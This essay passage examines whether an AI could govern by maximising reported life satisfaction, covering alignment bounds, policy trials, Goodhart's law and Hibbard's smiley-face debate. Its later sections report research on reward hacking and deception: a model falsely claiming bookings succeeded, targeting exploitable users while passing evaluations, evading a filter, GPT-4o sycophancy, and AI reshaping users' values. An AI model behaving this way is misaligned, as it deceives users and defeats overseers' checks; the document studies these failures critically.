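No AI could meet that definition perfectly, so Berdoz and Wattenhofer ask for one that is "probably approximately aligned". With high probability, its decision rule must achieve a sum within some permitted shortfall, ε, of the best possible. They prove that a computer can carry out such a rule if, for every state and every action, the world model's error D satisfies

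D < ε²(1 − γ)⁶ / (8R²)

where R is the length of the satisfaction scale. The error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D = Σ p(s) × ln[p(s) / m(s)]

The sum is over every possible next state s, where p(s) is the real probability of that state and m(s) is the world model's estimate. D is zero if p(s) and m(s) are equal for every state. If a policy has a 50% chance of working and the model's estimate is 60%, D is about 0.02.

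Suppose the AI uses the plain average on a scale from 0 to 10, γ is 0.95, and the permitted shortfall is 10. That is a generous allowance, because losing half a point of satisfaction every year for ever also comes to 0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 10. The condition becomes

D < 10² × 0.05⁶ / (8 × 10²) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹

If an event had a 50% chance, a model that met this limit would have to give it a probability between 49.997% and 50.003%. Another result converts D into satisfaction. At this limit, the model's prediction of next year's average satisfaction could be wrong by at most about 0.0006 points, less than a hundredth of the gap between A and B.

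The limit is so low because small errors can grow at several steps of the proof. With γ at 0.95, the whole future is worth 20 times as much as one year, so an error about next year's state can grow 20-fold as it carries into later years. Planning many years ahead adds a new error at each step, which can multiply the total by 20 again, and acting on the plan year after year can multiply it by 20 a third time. The error can then double, because the AI may overrate the option it picks and underrate the one it rejects. An error of 0.0006 points could therefore grow 16,000-fold, to about 10. Layard and De Neve's discount rate of 1.5% a year gives the future more weight, and with the same allowance of half a point a year it would lower the limit on D to about 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹.

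This condition is sufficient but not necessary. An AI with a much worse world model could still choose well, because errors do not always point in the most harmful direction. If it overestimated A and B by the same amount, it would still rank them correctly. But the theorem would no longer guarantee anything, so the AI would be relying on luck or on some other argument. Nobody could confirm that a model met the condition, because that would require knowing the real probabilities, so Berdoz and Wattenhofer suggest using a cautious estimate of the error instead.

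Their proof also describes a procedure in which the AI uses the world model to generate possible futures for each action, asks people how satisfied they would be in each, and works out which action leads to the best results. Under their formulas, with the numbers above, the AI would have to look at least 158 years ahead and generate billions of futures for each action at each step, even if the world model were perfect. Nearly all the region's adults would have to rate those futures. Berdoz and Wattenhofer accept that the procedure is demanding and hope somebody will find a more efficient one. They see the accuracy of the world model as the harder problem, and think such decision rules are unlikely to become a primary tool for social decisions because the rules would be maximising "a dubious approximation of social welfare".

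### Avoiding disaster instead

They therefore propose a weaker standard. A decision rule is "safe" if, with high probability, it never takes an action expected to make it impossible for later decisions, however good, to keep future welfare above a chosen minimum. Any AI can be made to meet this standard, even one whose reasoning nobody understands, because a separate program can use the world model to check each action the AI might take and block those it cannot verify as safe.

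This is much easier to achieve. Suppose the floor is 100, equivalent to an average satisfaction of 5 every year, and the world model predicts that good decisions would keep the average at 7.5. Ignoring sampling error, the program could approve an action with a limit on the model's error as high as about 0.11 points, instead of 0.0006. With a much worse model, the program would block every action and the AI would stop governing.

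The standard would not help to choose between A and B, since neither policy would bring the region close to the floor. It would also let an AI make a fifth of the population miserable as long as the average stayed high enough. It keeps a good future possible but does not ensure that the AI will bring one about. It is more useful for limiting an AI that already has permission to govern than for justifying that permission.

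### Testing the two policies on people

The obvious way to find out whether policy B is better than policy A is to try both. A randomised trial assigns people to the policies at random, so any difference in average satisfaction beyond what chance would produce comes from the policies. Frijters and colleagues would like councils, firms and schools to run many such experiments. Their model is the British Empire's network of botanical gardens, which gave farmers new plants to try and sent reports of what had grown well to Kew Gardens in London. They also warn that life satisfaction is so volatile that precise estimates need many people.

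The gap between A and B is 0.07 points on average. If answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting that gap, at the usual 5% significance level, needs this many people under each policy:

n = 2 × 2² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.07² = 12,800

A government could run that trial, but it would measure the gap only to within about 0.05 points either way. A typical result would be that B is better by between 0.02 and 0.12 points. Even if all one million adults took part, the margin of error would be about 0.008 points, still a dozen times larger than the error the theorem allows.

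Finding out who loses can be easier than finding the average gap. The 200,000 would be 0.25 points worse off under B than under A, and a trial could detect this with about 1,000 of them under each policy. But the AI would have to identify this group in advance, because if it searched through hundreds of possible groups afterwards, some would appear to lose by chance.

Many policies cannot be randomised person by person. A government can offer therapy to some people and not to others, but everyone in a town breathes the same air and uses the same roads, so researchers have to randomise whole towns for policies that affect these. Suppose they survey 1,000 people in each town, and 1% of the variation in satisfaction is between towns. They would need about 11 times as many respondents as if they could randomise individuals, or roughly 140 towns under each policy. Researchers can rarely randomise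 interest rates or the design of the tax system, even by town.

Stutzer's *Happiness and public policy* adds that a policy that does best in trials may work less well later. Researchers often run a trial where they expect the largest benefits, with people who are keen to take part. A policy can also work differently when everyone gets it. Coaching may help a few unemployed people find work partly because they get jobs that others would have got, and that advantage disappears if everyone has a coach. Picking the winner of many trials creates a further bias. If an AI tested 100 useless policies in separate trials of the size above, the best would appear to raise satisfaction by about 0.06 points through luck alone, nearly as much as B's advantage over A. A second trial of the winner before the policy became law would usually expose the mistake.

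### One extra year of school

Where a trial is impossible, researchers look for a change in the law that treated similar people differently. In 1972, Britain raised the school-leaving age from 15 to 16 for people born after 1 September 1957. Somebody born that August could leave school a year earlier than somebody born a few weeks later, though the two were probably similar otherwise.

*Do Dropouts Drop Out Too Soon?* (Oreopoulos 2002) combined this reform with earlier ones, including the rise in the school-leaving age from 14 to 15 in Britain in 1947 and in Northern Ireland in 1957. The satisfaction data came from surveys of 87,475 people in Britain and Ireland between 1973 and 1998. An extra year of compulsory schooling raised the share of people satisfied with their lives by about 5 percentage points, and the findings held up when Oreopoulos used only one of the reforms. People who had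 to stay on also earned about 12% more, but higher income seemed to explain only about 40% of the gain in satisfaction. In the published version, Oreopoulos (2007) put the gain in lifetime wealth at about 15%.

If this is right, the law made people better off by overriding their choice to leave school. But Clark and Jung's *Does Compulsory Education Really Increase Life Satisfaction?* (2017) found no evidence that the 1972 reform raised satisfaction, and many of its estimates were negative. It used a British survey from 1996 to 2008, when the first people the reform had kept in school were about 38 to 51. Clark and Jung conclude that the earlier benefit does not seem to have lasted.

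So an AI could get the direction of the effect wrong depending on which years of data it learned from. According to *Happiness and public policy*, the table of key findings that Frijters and colleagues drew up for governments contains the negative estimate. An AI that relied on that table alone might let people leave school earlier. Stutzer doubts that either estimate is much help in judging other ways of lengthening education, such as starting school younger, which would replace care at home instead of delaying work.

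Other research on the same reform gives reason for caution about the positive result. In *Does longer compulsory schooling affect mental health?*, Avendano, de Coulon and Nafilyan (2020) found that the reform did not improve mental health. They argue that keeping teenagers in school longer has effects beyond the qualifications they gain. Clark and Cummins (2020) used England's complete records of births and deaths and a nearly complete electoral register, and found that raising the leaving age had not lengthened people's lives, increased the value of their homes, or led them to live in higher-status places.

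Better records do not always settle such questions. *The Wage Returns to Education over the Life-Cycle* (2015) followed the earnings of people affected by the 1972 reform for almost 40 years. Comparing those born just before and just after the cut-off date suggested that men gained nothing at best. The paper argues that this method is unreliable here and finds a gain of 7% with a different one. The answer depended on the method even though wages are much easier to measure than happiness.

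A policy may not have a single effect on happiness. Bertermann, Kamhöfer and Schildberg-Hörisch (2023), in *More Education Does Make You Happier*, report that education raises the life satisfaction of people with jobs and lowers that of people without them. An education reform could then make people happier in a boom and less happy in a recession. The disagreement between North American and European studies of cigarette taxes may also reflect differences between places. An AI would need to know which conditions a policy's effect depends on and predict those conditions.

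### Predicting who is satisfied

Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*, used surveys of more than a million people in Germany, Britain and the United States to test how well machine learning predicts life satisfaction. They compared ordinary regression with gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees. The results below show the share of the differences in life satisfaction that each method explained among people whose answers were not used to train it.

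| | Usual facts, regression | Usual facts, boosting | Nearly all survey questions, regression | Nearly all survey questions, boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 10% | 13% | 28% | 32% |
| Britain | 13% | 13% | 22% | 24% |
| United States | 12% | 14% | 27% | 28% |

The facts usually used to predict happiness include age, health, income and employment. Asking people about more things improved predictions far more than using a more sophisticated method. Oparina and colleagues think surveys of this kind can explain at most about 30% of the variation in reported happiness. That is roughly half the theoretical limit, which is below 100% because people give somewhat different answers when asked twice. *Identifying the top predictors of student well-being across cultures* reached a similar figure of 33.6% for students, and its five best predictors alone accounted for 31.2%.

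*Predicting life satisfaction using machine learning and explainable AI* (2025) reports a model that sorts people into categories of life satisfaction with 93.8% accuracy. But a model can score highly on such a task just by always guessing the most common category. On a measure that gives every category equal weight, this model scored 73%.

If answers have a standard deviation of 2, a model that explains 30% of the variance will typically misjudge a person's satisfaction by about 1.7 points. That would be a serious weakness in a system that made decisions about individuals. It matters less for choosing policies, because errors about individuals largely cancel out in an average, just as an insurer can set fair premiums without knowing whose house will burn down. Good predictions also allow smaller trials. If facts collected beforehand explain 30% of the variance, a trial needs about 30% fewer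 people, or roughly 9,000 under each policy.

The more serious problem is that an AI could predict who is satisfied without knowing what would make people more satisfied. In the British data, worrying a lot and feeling relaxed were among the three best predictors, but a government can't learn from this which policy would make people relaxed. People with higher incomes are more satisfied, but *Happiness and public policy* notes that being happy also changes how people behave, so some of them may earn more because they are happier. With more survey answers of the same kind, the AI could estimate the correlation more precisely, but it still couldn't determine how much of it comes from income raising satisfaction and how much from satisfaction raising income.

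Language models draw on a different source of information, since they are trained on much of what people have written about their lives. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being—But Not Equally Everywhere*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four models facts about 64,000 people in 64 countries and asked them to estimate each person's life satisfaction. The models were off by between 1.57 and 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for a simple regression. The models were least accurate for the least satisfied people, whom a government might most want to help.

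The models' mistakes followed a pattern. Three of the four overestimated how closely education is linked to satisfaction, and all four underestimated the importance of feeling free. They also missed most of the differences between countries. To see why, the researchers gave the models invented studies linking satisfaction to things like hearing unicorn voices. Three of the models then applied the links to similar-sounding things not in the studies, which suggests they were relying on the wording. These models were small even at the time, and current ones are far more capable. Still, the test shows that a model can sound sensible about happiness while making mistakes that would distort policy. For example, a model that underestimated how much people value freedom would also underestimate the harm of taking decisions away from them.

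### Trying policies on simulated people

If experiments on real people are slow and expensive, an AI could experiment on simulated ones. An early attempt was *The AI Economist* (2020), by Stephan Zheng, Alexander Trott and colleagues, most of them at the software company Salesforce. In their simulation, a few characters gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses to earn money. Each learned by trial and error to get the most income for the least effort. Another AI set the income tax rates, shared the revenue equally, and learned which rates gave the best combination of total output and equality. Its rates scored 16% higher on that combination than those from a well-known formula in tax economics, even though the characters learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes. When human players took the characters' place in a simpler version of the game, the AI's rates scored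 about the same as the formula's.

The system could test far more tax systems than any country has tried. But its designers had decided what the characters wanted, so it could not learn what satisfies people. It could only work out which taxes would be best if people were like its characters.

Newer simulations use language models to simulate people. In *LLM Economist* (2025), Seth Karten and colleagues gave up to 100 characters incomes and backgrounds based on American census data, and had another language model set their taxes. The characters were better off under these taxes than under the tax formula, and letting them vote periodically improved the result further. *AgentSociety* (2025), by Jinghua Piao and colleagues, simulated more than 10,000 people and gave them a basic income, after which the simulated people spent more and became less depressed.

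A real experiment suggests that such a simulation could miss how quickly a policy's benefits fade. The American organisation OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Stress and mental distress fell in the first year, but by the second year the improvement had gone. A language model trained on text about adaptation might predict that the improvement would fade, but somebody would have to check whether it predicts the right speed.

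Researchers have begun to test how well language models predict people's responses. Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and it also did well on experiments that were unpublished when its training data ended. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and had a language model imitate them. The imitations matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. In a larger comparison in 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues found that the correlation between people and their "digital twins" averaged only about 0.2 across 164 outcomes.

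These results are compatible, because the average effect of a message is easier to predict than how one person's answer will differ from another's. The average matters more for choosing policies. But most survey experiments measure what people say minutes after reading something, and the AI would need to predict how they will feel after living under a law for years. A high correlation also shows only that a model ranks effects well, not that it estimates their size correctly. If it exaggerated every effect threefold, the correlation would be the same, and a policy whose benefits were smaller than its costs could appear worthwhile.

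### What a better AI could and could not fix

A more capable AI would remove many of these obstacles. It could reanalyse every schooling study with every reasonable method and report which conclusions hold across them. It could search tax, health and school records for changes in the law that nobody has thought to study, and design trials that need fewer people. The mistakes that small language models made in 2025 are weak evidence of what later models will do. If the same people answered short surveys every month, much of the random variation in their answers would average out.

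An AI could not extract information that the data do not contain. For example, a limited number of people were born in the weeks around 1 September 1957, and greater intelligence would not increase that number. Some policies have no close precedent. The AI would also have to apply what it learned from the past to a society that AI is changing, where losing a job, for instance, may come to mean something different.

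Time is the hardest limit, because a trial can observe only a policy's early effects. At a discount rate of 1.5% a year, a ten-year trial would directly observe only about 14% of the value of a permanent improvement. Researchers can sometimes predict late effects from early ones. In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and colleagues used the first year and a half of results from a Californian job-training programme to accurately estimate its effect on employment over nine years. This works if the early results capture everything that matters later. If compulsory schooling raised satisfaction at 30 but no longer did so at 45, as Clark and Jung's comparison with earlier research suggests, an AI that relied on the early results would have overestimated the benefits in later decades.

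In the example, A and B have all their effects within a year, so the region could compare them after a year. But if an AI imposed B on everyone, there would be nobody living under A for comparison. The region could instead adopt A, as it voted to, and let towns that wanted to try B do so for a year. People in those towns would probably already like B, so if enough towns volunteered, a lottery could decide which of them got it.

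## What happens when the happiness score becomes the target

Suppose some towns try policy B for a year, and everybody knows that their survey scores will decide whether the whole region gets it. Anyone who wants B now has a reason to raise those scores, whether or not B improves people's lives. Officials could move the survey to the week of the summer festival. Residents who like B could answer 9 when they would otherwise say 7. An AI running the trial could start a campaign that encourages people to think better of the lives they already have.

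Such a campaign could score higher than B. If it led all one million adults to rate the same lives 0.15 points higher for a year, the survey would show a gain of 150,000 WELLBYs, compared with 120,000 for B. At HM Treasury's price per WELLBY, the campaign's gain would be worth £1.95 billion, although people's lives would be no better.

### Goodhart's law

Survey answers are a fairly good guide to people's lives today partly because little depends on them. By Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated in 1975, they are likely to become a worse guide once a government steers by them. To see how, write a society's average answer as

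R = H + D

where H is how satisfied people really are and D is whatever makes their answers higher or lower than that. While nobody gains from changing D, a policy that raises R has probably raised H. Once R decides which policies survive, changing D pays as well as changing H, and it may be much cheaper.

Choosing policies by their effect on the happiness score can favor those that distort it, even if nobody intends to cheat. Suppose an AI considers 1,000 proposals, of which 900 work only by improving people's lives and 100 work mostly by making people answer more generously. If 1% of the first group and 30% of the second would raise the average answer by more than 0.15 points, then 9 proposals from the first group and 30 from the second pass that mark. About three-quarters of the top proposals would then be distorting ones, even though these were only a tenth of the list.

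Frey and Stutzer connect the law with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of economic models. Lucas argued that a new way of making policy changes what people expect and therefore how they behave, so equations fitted to their old behaviour may stop working. An AI trained on decades of survey answers would have learned from people who had no reason to think their answers would affect their taxes.

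### Officials who alter the figures

Frey and Stutzer's complaint about the "benevolent dictator" comes with a model of what real governments maximise:

G = G(H, P, I)

H is citizens' happiness, P is the private benefits that politicians get from power, and I is their party's ideological goals. The government chooses its policies to make G as large as possible, but it also needs enough votes to stay in office:

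V(H, X, Y) ≥ V′

V is the government's vote and V′ is the vote it needs. X stands for the things its policies affect and Y for influences beyond its control.

A government that is sure of re-election pursues its own mixture of H, P and I, while one that might lose pursues votes. Winning votes may not make people happier, because voters do not hold a government responsible for all its effects on their happiness and also judge it on things that hardly affect their happiness. So a government in this model maximises happiness only if it fears defeat and whatever wins votes also makes people happy.

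If voters judge politicians by a figure, politicians can manipulate it. Some governments stopped counting the long-term unemployed as part of the workforce, which lowered the official unemployment rate without finding anyone a job. Countries that wanted to join Europe's monetary union had to keep budget deficits below 3% of national income and public debt below 60%. Many, most notably Greece and Italy, met these limits with accounting tricks that were legal but defeated the purpose of the rules.

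A government that cannot alter one happiness figure can promote another. Frey and Stutzer (2010), in *Happiness and Public Choice*, expect governments and pressure groups to pick whichever indicator suits them or to invent a new one. British ministers could pick from the four well-being questions the ONS already asks and point to whichever answer had improved.

Baum (2024) points out in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that somebody could bias an AI that follows a society's combined values by manipulating whose values it includes, how it measures them or how it combines them. With a happiness score, officials could leave people in care homes out of the survey, ask about life satisfaction straight after a question about happy memories, or choose a formula that favours their own supporters.

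They could also change who is there to answer. If the region's average is 7.5 and 50,000 adults with a score of 4 move away, the average among those who remain rises to about 7.68. That is a bigger rise than B would bring, and nobody who stayed is any happier. (An AI that maximised the sum would count the departures as a loss of 200,000 points, so it would have the opposite incentive.)

An independent statistics office makes most of these tricks harder. Outsiders could spot the creative accounting in Europe because they had both the rules and the accounts. If the same AI wrote the questions, chose the sample, analysed the answers and picked the policies, outsiders might have nothing to compare its results with.

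### Citizens who answer strategically

Frey and Stutzer also expect people to misreport their happiness once they realise that politicians act on it. One person has little to gain from this, since answering 3 instead of 7 in a survey of 10,000 people lowers the average by only 0.0004 points. But they also lose nothing by answering falsely, and groups could coordinate their answers.

The 200,000 people who would lose from B could easily defeat it this way. B's advantage over A is 70,000 WELLBYs, which would disappear if 35% of the group answered one point lower than they felt after trying B. Supporters of B could do the reverse, and the AI would then be measuring which side was better organised. A referendum measures that too, but everybody knows that people vote to get their way, whereas an AI would treat the survey answers as evidence about people's lives.

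How people can gain by misreporting their happiness depends on how the AI uses their answers. Residents who want a new clinic to look effective have a reason to say they are miserable before it opens and delighted afterwards. If the AI gives extra weight to unhappy people, everyone has a reason to say they are unhappier than they are, and they gain more by exaggerating as that weight increases. Voting rules have a similar weakness. Baum cites proofs by Gibbard and Satterthwaite that, under common conditions, a voting rule cannot remove every incentive to vote tactically.

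No one knows how many people would misreport their happiness to influence policy. Frey and Stutzer give examples of governments that manipulated figures, but none of citizens who misreported their answers. People would find it harder to coordinate their answers if surveyors drew a new random sample each time and didn't tell them which policy the answers would help to judge. But people would then be helping to decide policies without knowing it.

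### An AI without private interests

One reply to Frey and Stutzer is that their model describes politicians, whereas an AI has no salary, party or career to protect. The terms P and I therefore drop out of its objective, leaving only H. Its makers could also publish the objective for anyone to inspect, which is impossible with a minister's motives.

Somebody has to write the AI's objective and can change it later. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) calls an AI directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it pursues the goals of society as a whole, including everybody it affects. In one of the paper's examples, a man called Mark builds a system that recommends posts on a social network to keep people using it. The system increases political polarisation, and Mark leaves it as it is. It does what Mark wants but harms other people, so it is directly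 but not socially aligned.

The operator of a happiness AI would have private interests and an ideology, like any politician. An operator who owned a chain of clinics, for instance, might have the AI test more policies that involve clinics. The only constraint on politicians in Frey and Stutzer's model is the risk of losing an election, which the operator would not face under AI rule. Under delegation, a legislature could assign the objective, the survey and the AI to different bodies, so that no single body could quietly change all three.

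Even if those safeguards work and the AI pursues only reported happiness, it would have a reason to change the people who fill in the survey.

### Hibbard's proposal

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed giving superintelligent machines an unconditional love for all humans. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build that recognition into more intelligent machines, which would be rewarded when people were happy and penalised when they were not. Hibbard developed the idea in papers in 2004 and 2008. The 2008 paper proposed a social contract requiring any mind with much more than normal human intelligence to value the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds.

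Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, answered that Yudkowsky was assuming a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

In a 2008 essay, *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky replied that being able to tell two things apart does not settle which of them to count. Suppose a machine learns what a smile is from photographs of smiles, frowns, cats and boats. Many rules fit those photographs, some of which count a molecular smiley as a smile, and nothing in the photographs shows which rule the makers had in mind. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story, possibly untrue, about army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. It passed their tests but failed the Pentagon's.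 The network had learned to recognise the weather, because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days.

He adds that a perfect definition of a smile would not be enough. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work. Once it became powerful enough, it could fix people's faces in a permanent smile.

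In a June 2006 mailing-list exchange, Hibbard had already proposed ways to block several such shortcuts. The machine should average happiness over people, so that it would gain nothing simply by changing their number, and it should give unhappiness extra weight. It should also score the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it would have no reason to kill miserable people. Another list member, Robin Lee Powell, replied that the machine could find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard answered that few people would recognise the result as long-term life satisfaction, which they look for in people who are active, have love in their lives, do meaningful work and enjoy conversation. Hibbard said the machine would learn to recognise satisfaction in the same way, and would keep relearning this as people changed.

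Six years later, Hibbard withdrew the proposal. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he accepted that the machine would get the most reward by modifying humans to make them easier to satisfy. He described this as one case of a general problem with learning from rewards, which Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey had identified, and called the argument about smiley faces moot.

Yudkowsky first accused Hibbard of proposing a machine that misidentifies happiness, as the smiley-face machine does. Hibbard later admitted a different error. The machine in his retraction could recognise satisfaction perfectly and produce a great deal of it, but by altering people to make them satisfied. A life satisfaction survey largely avoids the first problem, because people supply the number themselves, but it doesn't prevent the second. Relearning makes the second worse, since the machine would learn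 what satisfaction is from people it had already altered.

Frey and Stutzer give two milder examples. A government could lower people's material expectations so that they appreciated what they got, or it could hand out a "happiness pill". Whether the resulting contentment belongs in H or in D depends on whether feelings are all that matters, and we cannot settle that by observing R. Frey and Stutzer would let people decide, when they agree on a constitution, how far a government may change their preferences.

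### Objectives that an AI can influence

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out when an AI has a reason to change the people it serves. In their model, a person's outlook is everything that affects how they judge events. The AI's actions can change this outlook, and a person can score the same event differently under different outlooks.

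In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob does not want to see them, so he scores the first one −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one +100. If the AI adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, showing him conspiracy theories beats doing nothing from the third one onwards. Bob ends up satisfied, even though the AI did something he objected to.

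Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two outlooks and no way back from the second to the first. If people with the new outlook would give higher scores on average than the AI could ever get from people with the old one, an AI that looks far enough ahead will change them. Suppose changing the region's outlook lowers everyone's satisfaction by one point for a year and raises it by 0.15 points in every later year. Without a discount on later years, an AI that looks five years ahead would lose 0.4 points per person by changing the outlook, so it leaves people alone, while one that looks 20 years ahead would gain 1.85 points and makes the change.

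Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of time horizon reliably prevents an AI system from influencing people in unwanted ways. This matters for an AI meant to raise happiness over the long run. Shortening its horizon would remove some incentives for such influence but create others. For example, clickbait gets attention today but later loses a website its readers' trust, and only a system that looks further ahead will account for that loss.

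### What training for approval has done

Developers have trained language models on people's approval for years. The best-known failure of this training is sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well almost all the time. After a few rounds of training, it told users it had booked their flights when the booking had failed, because users could not see the error and gave bad news low ratings. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or turn to violence.

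The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users likely to reward such encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users and encouraged only them, giving everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing.

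The users were simulated, and the researchers had designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. But a similar, much milder problem arose with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

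OpenAI released the flawed new version because its scores were good, even though some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. A small group of users had also tried it and seemed to like it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact condition for when training on approval makes this problem worse. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it does not. Let r be the reward that the answer earns, and β how hard the training pushes the model towards high rewards. Then

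change in sycophancy = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)]

Cov is the covariance and E is the average, both taken over the answers the model would have given before this training. If β is small, the change is roughly β × Cov(A, r), so sycophancy rises if agreeing answers tend to score higher and falls if corrections do. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief half the time, and agreement scores 0.2 higher than correction. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05, so with β at 1 the model will agree about 5 percentage points more often.

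Training on approval is only one source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested three open models on three measures of sycophancy after each stage of training. Before training on people's preferences, when the models had only learned to predict text and copy example answers, their scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier evidence, which was also mixed. One study found sycophancy in models with no preference training, but the result did not hold for OpenAI's models.

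These findings are compatible with the formula, which predicts an increase only if the preference data reward agreement. But they suggest that an AI could learn to flatter from the text it reads, even if nobody rewards it for satisfying people.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential to distort people's beliefs, values or actions got a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. The researchers note that the higher ratings could reflect a real wish to hand decisions over to the AI.

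In a small number of cases, the researchers could see what users did next. Those who had sent partners or relatives messages written by Claude often regretted it. Most of those who had come to believe in conspiracies and acted on that belief expressed no regret. Asking people later how satisfied they are might therefore detect the first kind of harm and miss the second.

People give a thumbs-up within minutes, to the system they are judging, whereas a statistics office measures life satisfaction by asking about life as a whole. Flattery alone would probably not raise that score for long. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. *Position* (2026) similarly blames sycophancy on judging answers over too short a period, and argues for training language models to serve people's wellbeing.

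According to *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), designers of recommender systems, which choose what people see online, mostly ended up measuring long-term value by whether people kept using the product, and nobody has yet solved the problem of optimising for long-term wellbeing. A good survey would be a better measure than continued use. But Hibbard's machine, too, was meant to maximise long-term life satisfaction, and a government has far more ways to change people than a chatbot does.

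### Judging by people's earlier values

The obvious remedy for an AI that changes people's judgement is to ask them before it does. The region's adults could say today whether they want a campaign that would make them rate their lives more highly, and the AI would have to accept their answer even if the campaign would have changed their minds. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules about whose judgement should count. Five of these rules would treat the campaign as follows.

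| Whose judgement counts | Does the AI run the campaign? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People as they are at each moment | Yes, if the later gains exceed any early loss | Rewards the AI for changing people |
| People as they are at the end | Yes, if it wins them over | Ignores what they wanted before |
| People as they are at the start | Only if they want it now | Holds people to views they may outgrow |
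| People as they would have become without the AI | Only if those people would want it | Gives up changes for the better that only the AI could bring about |
| Every outlook people might come to have | Only if none of them objects | May allow the AI to do nothing at all |

Having the AI follow the values people held at the start would have protected Bob. But if Bob already believed conspiracy theories when the AI arrived, then under the same rule, the AI would maintain those beliefs and restore them if he started to have doubts. If a region had fixed its values in the 1950s, its AI would have worked to preserve that decade's views on women and homosexuality.

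The rule does not even stop the AI from changing people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man most wants to become a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he becomes. Asking people again every few years would let their values develop, but by then the AI may have influenced their answers.

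### Hidden and varied measures

A government could also check the happiness score against things the AI does not try to maximise. Kaiser and Oswald found that dissatisfied people are more likely to leave their jobs, homes and partners. If reported satisfaction rose but people left just as often, it might be that only their answers had changed. Questions about things that have not changed, such as how dark a circle is, could show whether people had started to use higher numbers for everything. Those questions would not detect a campaign aimed only at how people rate their lives, and an effect of 0.15 points might be too small to detect in the number of people who quit their jobs.

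Checks like these lose some of their value once the AI has to satisfy them. Williams and colleagues had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the first model from lying about bookings, but that model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The second model often missed this. In other settings the filter reduced harmful behaviour, though no version they tried worked best in every setting.

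Keeping the checks secret would make them harder to game, but an AI that governs for years might infer them from which of its policies officials reject. The public also couldn't examine secret checks and would have to trust whoever ran them. It would be safer for an independent office to choose measures at random from a large published list after the policy has taken effect. Experts should also be able to stop a policy even if it scores well. OpenAI had such experts but gave the users' ratings more weight.

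### Limits on influence

The most direct remedy is to forbid the AI to change people's outlooks. Carroll and colleagues consider a rule under which those outlooks must develop exactly as they would have without the AI. In most of their examples, this rule allows the AI only to do nothing. Governments change how people think all the time, through schools, health campaigns and the treatment of depression, and many of those changes are welcome. A total ban would rule out some of the policies most likely to make people happier.

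Narrower limits are more practical. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that stops a model from becoming more sycophantic than it was before training, while changing the rest of its behaviour as little as possible. This requires identifying answers that endorse a false belief, and there is no similar way to identify a false happiness score of 8 out of 10. Legislators could instead ban the AI from particular methods, such as controlling the survey, the news or political advertising, or giving people drugs without their consent. They would miss some methods, and a capable AI would probably find them.

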